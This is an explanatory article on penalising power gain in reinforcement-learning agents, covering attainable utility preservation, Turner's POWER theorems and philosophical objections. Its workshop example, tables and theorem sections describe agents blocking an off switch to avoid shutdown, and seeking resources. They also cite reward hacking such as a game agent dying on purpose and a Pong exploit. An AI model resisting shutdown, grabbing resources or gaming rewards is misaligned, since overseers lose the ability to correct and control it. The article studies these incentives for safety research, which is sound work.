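# Penalising power gain in reinforcement-learning agents

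## Reward, return and the ability to obtain reward later

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. To penalise power gain, the designers subtract something from the reward when an action leaves the agent better able to pursue goals later. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed one family of such penalties, called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

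### A paperclip workshop as a decision process

Suppose an agent controls nine machines that each make one paperclip a day. On any day, the agent can run the machines and make nine clips, leave them idle and spend the day gaining control of a tenth, or do nothing. Once it has the tenth machine, it can make ten clips a day for as long as it likes. This is a small-scale version of a common example in writing on AI risk. The LessWrong entry *paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that always prefers whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips, and that seeks matter and energy for that purpose.

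The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, give it a chapter of its own, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states, s (here, nine machines or ten);
- a set of actions, a (make clips, gain a machine, do nothing);
- a transition function, T, which gives the probability of each next state, s′, once the agent has taken action a in state s;
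- a reward function, R(s,a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s (here, one unit per clip);
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

Every transition in the workshop is certain, but the framework also allows uncertain ones. It does require the Markov property, which means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the owner of the tenth machine were coming to collect it on Friday, the state would have to include the day of the week as well as the number of machines.

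With γ = 0.9, a clip tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a clip today, and a clip the day after that is worth 0.81. The return is the sum of all rewards, discounted this way. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a finite return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Under the policy "make clips every day", the workshop agent collects 9, then a discounted 8.1, then 7.29, and so on, for a return of 90. Under the policy "gain the tenth machine, then make clips every day", it collects nothing on the first day, then a discounted 9, then 8.1, and so on, again for a return of 90.

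### Optimal value and its two parts

How good a state is depends on what the agent will do from there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a five-by-five grid in which one square, A, gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a square on the far edge. An agent that moves at random can expect a return of only 8.8 from A, less than the immediate reward of 10, because it is likely to bump into the edge afterwards and lose points. An agent that acts as well as possible can expect 24.4.

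The optimal value V*(s) is the second sort of number: the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the largest expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The two are related by a short identity:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V*(s′)]

E is the expected value over the possible next states. R(s,a) is the immediate reward, which the agent gets on this step. The term γ · E[V*(s′)] is the future return, the discounted reward still obtainable from the next state onward. Square A on the grid has a value of 24.4, which is an immediate reward of 10 plus 0.9 times 16.0, the value of the square where the agent lands. Square B gives an immediate reward of 5 and leads to a different square, also with a value of 16.0. The future return is therefore 14.4 in both cases, and A and B differ in value only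 because their immediate rewards differ.

In the workshop, the difference goes the other way. V* is 90 with nine machines and 100 with ten, because ten clips a day forever are worth 10/(1 − 0.9).

| Action with nine machines | Immediate reward | V* of the next state | Future return | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make clips | 9 | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Gain a tenth machine | 0 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 90 | 81 | 81 |

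Making clips and gaining a machine have the same Q*, which is 9 higher than the Q* of doing nothing. When the agent makes clips, all 9 are immediate reward, and the next state is no better than if it had done nothing. When it gains a machine, all 9 are future return. An agent that ranks actions by Q* ranks these two equally, because Q* contains only the sum of immediate reward and future return.

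The tie is easily broken. If a day's effort brought in two machines instead of one, gaining them would have a Q* of 0.9 × 110, or 99, and making clips would have a Q* of 98.1. The gap is small because Q* is calculated for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. An agent that makes clips today can still go after the machines tomorrow, so it gets them only a day later.

The discount factor matters as much as the number of machines. At γ = 0 only the present step's reward counts, so the agent makes clips. At γ = 0.99 making clips every day has a return of 900, while gaining the tenth machine first has a return of 990. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* involves the same trade-off between immediate and later reward. One action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing on the next step, and the other gives nothing now and 2 on the next step. After either, the agent returns to where it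 started. At γ = 0.5 the two policies tie, with a return of 4/3 each. Above 0.5 the agent should choose the delayed reward.

In that exercise the agent acquires nothing by waiting and just receives its reward later. The same chapter describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans, for which the best action may also earn no immediate reward. When its charge is low, the robot can search for cans and risk a reward of −3 if the battery runs flat, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go home to recharge. Recharging earns zero on that step, so its entire value is the discounted value of having a full battery. The identity represents a delayed reward, a full battery and a tenth machine in the same way, as a better next state, and does not distinguish between the reasons the state is better.

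Solving for V* and Q* exactly requires an accurate model of the environment, a lot of computation and a state description with the Markov property. Sutton and Barto regard these conditions as rarely true in practice. They estimate that the fastest computers of the time would have needed thousands of years to solve backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states. Real agents work with learned approximations, so outside toy problems, a penalty that depends on V* or Q* will depend on an estimate of them.

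### Doing nothing, attainable utility and power

Judging whether an action has made an agent more able to do something requires a baseline for comparison. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a no-op, written ∅, which is the action of doing nothing, and assume that it is always available to the agent. Other people and processes carry on while the agent does nothing. In the workshop, an agent that takes the no-op loses a day's production and keeps its nine machines.

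Some environments have no neutral action to serve as a no-op. Letting go of the wheel of a car on the motorway, for example, is hardly neutral. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent moving down a branching tree, where it must choose a branch at every step and each choice closes off options. He suggested that a good no-op keeps the agent able to pursue whatever objective its designers might later want to give it, though he remembered concluding that this was incomplete. He expected methods of this kind to have a lot of trouble when an agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on goals that nobody has told it.

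A designer can compute the optimal value V* for any reward function, including one that the agent is not pursuing. Turner and colleagues call this value attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could do at a given goal from its current state. The paperclip agent has an attainable utility for clips and another for staples, which it may never make. Suppose that the same machines could make staples at the same rate, and that the agent cannot give back a machine it has acquired.

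| Reward function | Attainable utility with nine machines | With ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per clip | 90 | 100 |
| 1 per staple | 90 | 100 |
| 1 per day for being switched on | 10 | 10 |
| 1 per day for controlling exactly nine machines | 10 | 0 |

The tenth machine helps with clips and staples, doesn't affect staying switched on, and ruins the odd goal of having exactly nine machines. Power, informally, is the ability to achieve goals in general, so one row of the table isn't enough to tell whether the agent has gained any. The simplest summary is the average attainable utility, which rises from 50 to 52.5 over these four goals. That result depends on which goals are included and how large their rewards are. Over the last two rows alone, the average falls from 10 to 5.

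Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin from such an average and then correct it. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where the expected value now runs over a distribution of reward functions, and where the reward depends on the state alone. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in state s and has no control over the reward for being there. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So the measure drops the reward of the present state and keeps what the agent can still bring about, which is close to the division between immediate reward and future return.

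Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, where the agent can only stay put, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, it can pick the better of the two, and POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. If it can visit the other state but not remain there, it can collect a better reward there only on every other step, and POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. At least for this distribution, POWER rises with the number of states the agent can reach and remain in. Turner and colleagues point out that under a distribution that rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER.

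### Why designers expect to get the reward wrong

If the reward of one unit per clip captured everything the workshop's owner cared about, gaining the tenth machine would be as good as making nine clips, and there would be no reason to stop the agent from maximising its return. But suppose the tenth machine belongs to the firm next door. The reward function has no term for ownership, so the agent's calculation stays the same.

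Omissions like this are hard to avoid. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli observe in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalising the many possible side effects is hard. *Conservative Agency* attributes specification errors to lack of time, human error and ignorance of how desirable different states are relative to one another. It also repeats a 2016 argument by Dario Amodei and others that an objective covering one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

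Designers also make mistakes when rewarding things they did think about. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In one of the chapter's exercises, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It never gets better at escaping because a slow escape earns as much as a quick one. The cases that Turner and colleagues collect in *Conservative Agency* include a video-game agent that purposely died before entering a level where points were harder to score, and a Pong player that exploited a learned reward predictor by volleying the ball indefinitely.

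Designers can notice a mistake and fix it. *Conservative Agency* models this as a game in rounds: the designers supply a reward function, the agent follows the best policy for it, the designers correct the function, and the agent optimises the new one. The agent's performance is the total reward it collects across all the rounds, as judged by the correct reward function, which nobody has fully written down at the start. A mistake that the designers can undo, such as a factory robot going to the wrong place, affects only one round. But if the robot breaks an expensive machine, it can collect less reward in every later round, including those in which its instructions are finally right. The paper defines conservative agency as optimising the stated reward while preserving the ability to optimise others.

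Under the proposal, the designers would subtract a penalty from the reward for gains in the agent's ability to obtain reward later, compared with doing nothing. On AXRP, Turner described a version that penalises the agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal, but not for just making widgets. In the workshop, the penalty would apply to the tenth machine but not to the nine clips.

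## Why penalise an agent for gaining power

The designers of the workshop agent could add an ownership term to its reward function to penalise it for taking the neighbour's machine. They would then need more terms for everything else an agent might take, break or block. Penalising power gain might cover the worst of these harms with one term, because agents with very different goals would cause them in much the same way, by gaining power.

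### From useful means to catastrophe

An extra machine helps an agent that wants to make paperclips as much as it helps one that wants to make staples. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many means are useful for a wide range of goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the leading version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: certain aims would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources, information and better cognitive abilities. An agent can't make paperclips once it has been destroyed, and if it is reprogrammed to minimise paperclips, there will probably be fewer of them. Most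 of these aims are ways of having or gaining power.

An agent with a wrong goal can do minor harm, such as wasting wire on extra paper clips, with the resources it already has. To do great harm, it would usually need more machines, money or access, and it would need to stop people from interfering. Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, argues that unless an agent has an "evil" utility function, it seems to have an incentive to hurt people only to become better able to achieve its own goals. If so, an agent with no incentive to gain power would have little incentive to cause a catastrophe.

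Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture links wrong goals to catastrophe: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe here is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would for almost everyone. Turner supports the conjecture with two claims. The first is that people can still make the future good as long as they keep control of it, since a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving things elsewhere. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. The conjecture covers agents acting in the real world, or in a similarly complex environment with other agents, so a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is not a counterexample.

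The proposal to penalise power gain relies on the contrapositive of this conjecture. A reader in the Alignment Forum thread *Human values are complicated and fragile* pointed out that Turner means that, for goals that are not evil, a catastrophic optimal policy is catastrophic because of power-seeking. The contrapositive is that if the optimal policy for such a goal involves no power-seeking, it is not catastrophic. Read literally, the conjecture implies instead that goals without catastrophic optimal policies tend to be aligned, which does not help a designer.

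The words "tend to" in the conjecture make this looser than a logical contrapositive. Suppose that 90 out of 100 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, 88 because of power gain and two for some other reason. The remaining ten involve neither power gain nor catastrophe. Two of the twelve goals without power gain are then catastrophic, which is too high a proportion to be reassuring. But if a penalty removes the incentive to gain power from the other 88, and nothing else makes their policies catastrophic, the number of catastrophic goals falls from 90 to two. The proposal therefore depends on the causal claim that the conjecture makes with "because". It also doesn't address the remaining two goals, which represent harm without power gain, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid.

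Penalising power gain is appealing because nobody has to specify human values. To learn those values, an agent would first have to pick out the humans in its model of the world and then work out what they want. The penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities, which the designer can estimate from its value functions. If the agent has not gained power over its designers, they can still turn it off when they dislike what it is doing.

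A drawback is that a penalty containing no information about values applies equally to good and bad agents. Designers who wanted an agent to stop other dangerous AI systems, for instance, would have to let it gain power. One commenter on TurnTrout's post doubted that an agent under such a penalty could do anything useful, and thought it hard for any penalty to be independent of values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still allow useful work.

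### What the POWER theorems prove

Turner and colleagues set out to prove part of this argument for optimal agents. They use the POWER measure, which takes what an agent can still achieve from a given state and averages it over many reward functions.

Suppose the workshop's owner reaches for the agent's off switch. If the agent does nothing, it enters the state Off and stays there forever. If it blocks the switch, it enters the state On and must then make either clips or staples forever. Each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9.

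In Off, the agent collects an average of 0.5 on every step, so the average optimal value is 5. In On, it collects an average of 0.5 once and then the better of two draws on every later step, so the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3, or 6.5. Subtracting the reward of the present state leaves 4.5 for Off and 6 for On. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9, gives a POWER of 1/2 for Off and 2/3 for On.

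The subtraction matters more when some states reliably give high reward. If every reward function gave an extra reward of 1 for being in On, the average optimal value of On would rise to 7.5. But the agent would have the same choices from there, and its POWER would still be 2/3.

A difference in POWER doesn't determine what an agent will do. To work that out, we can assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three permanent states in every possible order, with no reward for passing through On.

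| Off | Clips | Staples | Return from doing nothing | Best return from blocking | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 40.5 | Do nothing |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 40.5 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 81 | Block |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 81 | Block |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 81 | Block |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 81 | Block |

Blocking the switch is optimal in four of the six cases, even though none of the reward functions includes a term for survival. This is because two of the three permanent states are available only to an agent that stays on.

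A penalty on power gain should also discourage blocking, which raises the agent's POWER to 2/3, compared with 1/2 if it does nothing. A reader of Turner's post asked whether an agent would be penalised more for seizing control or for letting people put it in a box. Turner answered that seizing control would bring the larger penalty, because the comparison is with doing nothing. If the agent goes into the box by default, it incurs a heavy penalty for preventing that.

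Turner and colleagues turn this kind of count into theorems. They take any distribution of reward functions and shuffle which states get which rewards. They say a result holds for "most" distributions if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the opposite. One theorem states that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, whatever the discount factor. Another theorem compares two actions that each lead to a region the agent cannot reach in any other way. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger region is optimal at least as often.

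The result on shutdown applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards along the way don't matter. If it has alternatives, such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any given state. It can't leave a shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into the nearest ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while going the other way keeps thousands of other endings available. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score.

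The agent's patience also affects which action is optimal in the workshop. If the discount factor γ is below 0.5, a reward of 5 now is worth more than a reward of 10 one step later. Doing nothing then becomes optimal in the two rows where Off has a reward of 5, so shutdown is optimal in four of the six cases.

Seeking POWER is not optimal by definition either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action has a POWER of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet the action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The more powerful action eventually gives the agent every option that the other does, plus one more, but it is a detour unless the agent wants that extra option.

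These theorems need strong assumptions: the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully and behaves optimally, and the environment has the necessary symmetries, which irregular randomness can easily break. The count also gives every shuffled reward function the same weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that a reward function without bad power-seeking incentives may still be hard to specify. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the results extend from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense, and they have no formal account of when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else.

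### Agents that are trained and imperfect

No real agent in a complicated environment behaves optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. In their simplified version of Pac-Man, he can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. A procedure chooses between these outcomes based on a setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if swapping parts of the setting turns every choice of death into a choice of fruit.

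An agent that maximises utility has this property, as does one that takes a number from one to six as its setting and dies only on a one. An agent that always runs into the ghost does not, because it dies under every setting. When n different swaps each turn death into fruit, at least n times as many settings favour fruit as favour death. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, and a procedure that picks the move with the highest reward will choose a move other than "down" under at least four times as many reward settings as it will choose "down".

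Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful general-purpose system is one that people can direct to many tasks. Their result covers many procedures partly because its assumptions are weak. For example, an agent that picks at random among the three Pac-Man outcomes also survives more often than it dies, even though it isn't seeking anything.

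Optimal POWER is also misleading for imperfect agents. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent would come up with for each reward function. Under this definition, an agent can gain power without moving, by learning how its environment works.

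A deeper difficulty is that a trained agent may not be pursuing its reward. Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's later view that reward shapes a network during training without guaranteeing that the network will optimise reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for this by assuming only that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then give the agent a choice between shutting down and avoiding shutdown in a situation it did not meet in training, and prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown. In the workshop, the training rewards might determine how much the agent values clips but not how much it values being off. Many goals would fit that training equally well, and most of them could give the agent a reason to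 block the switch.

How far this applies to real systems depends on how many goals their training leaves possible. For example, training that included many situations with an off switch would rule out many of the goals that favour blocking the switch.

### Doubts from philosophers

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money from a bank robbery would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because of other values such as fairness and the welfare of others. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful or even that agents will pursue some of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state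 may seek power without wiping out its competitors, because it may also care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers the related objection that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith replies that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AIs with problematic objectives will have incentives to seek it by default, whether or not they resemble humans. He takes one version of the objection more seriously, which is that humans were not designed to avoid seeking power, and designers who try to build AIs that avoid it might not find it so hard. Penalising power gain is one way designers could try to do this.

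Thorstad's other main objection is to counting shuffled reward functions. In Thorstad's example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give the values of a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more shuffles that favour crime, but none of this makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if a well-trained agent values shutdown above harming people, the number of other ways to arrange its values doesn't show that it could easily have had one of them. This seems right for agents whose training has reliably shaped those values. It has less force against Krakovna and Kramar's result, which concerns the goals that training has failed to rule out.

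Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, then by the same theorems most reward functions favour entering it. A small change to the workshop has the same effect. Suppose an agent that lets the owner reach the switch can then choose whether a red, green or blue light shows while it stays off forever. The POWER of letting her reach the switch is now the expected maximum of three draws, or 3/4, which is more than the 2/3 for blocking her.

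The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value the three colours of light about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it abandons the style of argument used to predict shutdown avoidance. A count that reflects which differences an agent cares about requires information about the agent's goals.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also tests the thesis on agents with random desires, using decision theory instead of Markov decision processes. For a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. But Gallow finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that give the agent more choices later. The last is close to what the POWER theorems show. Gallow finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes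 that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. More basically, Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts can support any dangerous form of convergence.

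Tarsney is more favourable to the thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about, and assumes very little about the agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent to everything. If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would run at least a small risk to get it.

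Real options are rarely so easy to compare. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, there are ten possible outcomes. With one option, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, and the other nine are equally likely. With the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest.

| Agent's goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
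|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to make the good outcome more likely. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A designer who wants to penalise power gain faces the same problem, because any single number for power depends on assumptions about which goals count.

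The problem is smaller when more power is available. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be better placed to achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for AI agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less predictive for those in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. One agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends would all defer to whichever of them chose the pizza toppings, each friend has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

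These objections mostly concern how likely agents are to seek dangerous amounts of power, and so how much a penalty is needed. The contrapositive of Turner's conjecture is a separate claim. Even if Thorstad is right that few agents would disempower humanity, those few could still do it by gaining power. Tarsney also allows that an agent might be averse enough to power-seeking to outweigh power's usefulness, and the penalty is in effect an attempt to create that aversion. The harder problem for the proposal is the measure itself, since both Dreamland and the ten outcomes show that a formal measure of power can change with choices that seem to have little to do with danger.

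### Evidence from trained models

The clearest small examples come from simple agents. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, even though the keys were useful only for opening them. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then chopped them as fast as it could in new environments until it had deforested them. Thorstad considers such examples far too limited to support predictions of catastrophe, and expects broadly trained systems to make fewer such mistakes.

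Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what its users would object to, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when it finds a way to get more access while working on a task.

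## Penalising changes in the ability to reach other goals

In the first version of attainable utility preservation, the agent earns its ordinary reward but loses some of it whenever an action changes how well it could do at a small set of other goals. These goals can even be random, so the method doesn't need a list of everything people care about.

In the game that the designers and the agent play in rounds, the agent has to stay able to optimise a corrected reward function that nobody has written yet. Turner and colleagues think this is possible because an agent's abilities to reach different goals tend to be correlated. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor, and a broken machine interferes with the production of every kind of widget it could have made. If the same accidents interfere with the correct goal and with most other goals, an agent that preserves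 its ability to reach those other goals will usually preserve its ability to reach the correct one.

### From auxiliary goals to a penalty

The designers first choose a finite set of reward functions, called the auxiliary set, which need not include the correct one. Each function Rᵢ in the set has its own optimal action value, Qᵢ(s,a). The penalty adds up how far the action moves each of these values from where doing nothing would leave it:

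PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

In the paperclip workshop, the auxiliary set might contain the staple goal, the goal of being switched on and the odd goal of controlling exactly nine machines. With nine machines and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Auxiliary goal | Make clips | Gain a tenth machine | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per staple | 81 | 90 | 81 |
| 1 per day for being switched on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
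| 1 per day for controlling exactly nine machines | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| PENALTY | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Making clips has no penalty because the agent can still do everything else as well as if it had spent the day idle. Gaining the tenth machine raises one value by 9 and lowers another by 9, and both changes count towards the penalty.

The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designers gave 100 per staple instead of 1, the best way to make staples would stay the same, but the staple goal would contribute 900 to the penalty instead of 9. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a second quantity, which measures how well the agent could do at all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing for a step:

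SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

In the workshop, this sum is 81 + 10 + 10, or 101. Dividing by it works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise, the designers can divide by the penalty for some mild action. Adding a positive constant to an auxiliary reward function raises all its Q-values equally, which leaves PENALTY unchanged but increases the sum, and so weakens the scaled penalty. Dividing by the penalty for a mild action also avoids this problem.

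The full AUP reward is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

where λ, the penalty strength, is zero or more. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 18/101, or about 0.12, for gaining the tenth machine. Making clips every day and gaining the machine first used to tie with a return of 90 each, and now making clips wins narrowly. If a day's effort brought in two machines, λ would have to be about 34 to discourage it, because the workshop's rewards are so large compared with the scaled penalty.

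The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use two examples to explain why this is useful in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, which takes only a little extra time, but an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette whatever its reward, while a penalty of the right size would allow the omelette and still deter the agent from breaking the vase.

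### Learning the penalty

The agent does not know the auxiliary Q-values at first, so it learns them with Q-learning, a standard method that improves its estimates after every move. Suppose that action a has just taken the agent from state s to state s′. For each auxiliary function, the agent computes a target and moves its estimate towards it:

target = Rᵢ(s,a) + γ · maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′,a′)

new Qᵢ(s,a) = old Qᵢ(s,a) + α · (target − old Qᵢ(s,a))

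The learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves. If the old estimate is 80, the target is 90 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 85.

The agent then updates its estimate for R_AUP in the same way. It can learn about the auxiliary goals without pursuing them, because the maximum in the target is over all the actions it could take next, regardless of which one it takes. With 30 auxiliary functions, each move updates 31 sets of estimates. But the AUP reward is calculated from the auxiliary estimates, so early in training the agent is learning to collect a reward that keeps changing.

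Turner and colleagues prove that the learned AUP reward and its Q-values converge with probability 1. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a scale that converges to a positive number. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state while gradually becoming greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest estimated value. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.

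The theorem does not guarantee that the limiting policy is safe, because it holds for any auxiliary set and any λ, including λ = 0. It also does not limit the damage the agent can do while exploring, or show how long learning will take. It does not cover the gridworld experiments in the same paper, which keep α at 1 throughout. The constant α probably did little harm, because each move in those small worlds always has the same result, leaving no noise to average out. The theorem also does not cover neural networks that estimate Q-values in large environments.

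### What to compare an action with

The penalty above compares acting with doing nothing at the current step. Two simpler baselines each give the agent a reason to behave badly.

If the designers use the starting state as the baseline for judging the present state, the agent also loses reward for changes it didn't cause, such as a clock ticking or a person eating lunch. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally quickly with or without touching the dish. When its penalty uses attainable utility with the starting-state baseline, it takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

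The inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the present state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that history too, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to change what would have happened. In another level, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent loses reward on every step that the vase stays whole. The best policy is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

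Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with both problems. At each step, the agent compares taking the action with doing nothing, given everything that has already happened. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase stays whole if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalised for putting it back but not for leaving it alone. The baseline also accounts for how people have responded to the agent's earlier actions, since it starts afresh from the current state at each step.

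Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to undo good work, but because it resets the baseline at each step, it also penalises a lasting change only once. In the workshop, the agent loses reward on the day it gains the tenth machine and can then use the machine without further penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it would lose reward every day it kept the machine, roughly ten times as much in total at γ = 0.9.

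The penalty is also weaker when the no-op is not neutral, as when driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. They suggest comparing with an agent that keeps following the road, but acknowledge that this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

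### Why increases count as well as decreases

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure of change, relative reachability, penalises only losses of reachability. They define the reachability of state y from state x as the largest expected value of γ_rᴺ, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states compared with the baseline, counting any state that has become easier to reach as zero.

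They developed relative reachability because a simpler measure, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, doesn't distinguish small damage from large. Breaking one vase makes that state unreachable, and so does breaking a hundred. In one level, the agent has to move a box to get past it, and can push it either to the right or into a corner. Both pushes are irreversible. Even after pushing the box to the right, the agent can put it back only by ending up on the other side of it. The simpler measure therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter path, which wedges the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more because it makes more states unreachable.

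AUP includes relative reachability as a special case. If each auxiliary function rewards a single state, the attainable utilities become reachabilities, and the two methods differ only in that relative reachability ignores increases. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since nobody would object to the agent getting better at the correct goal.

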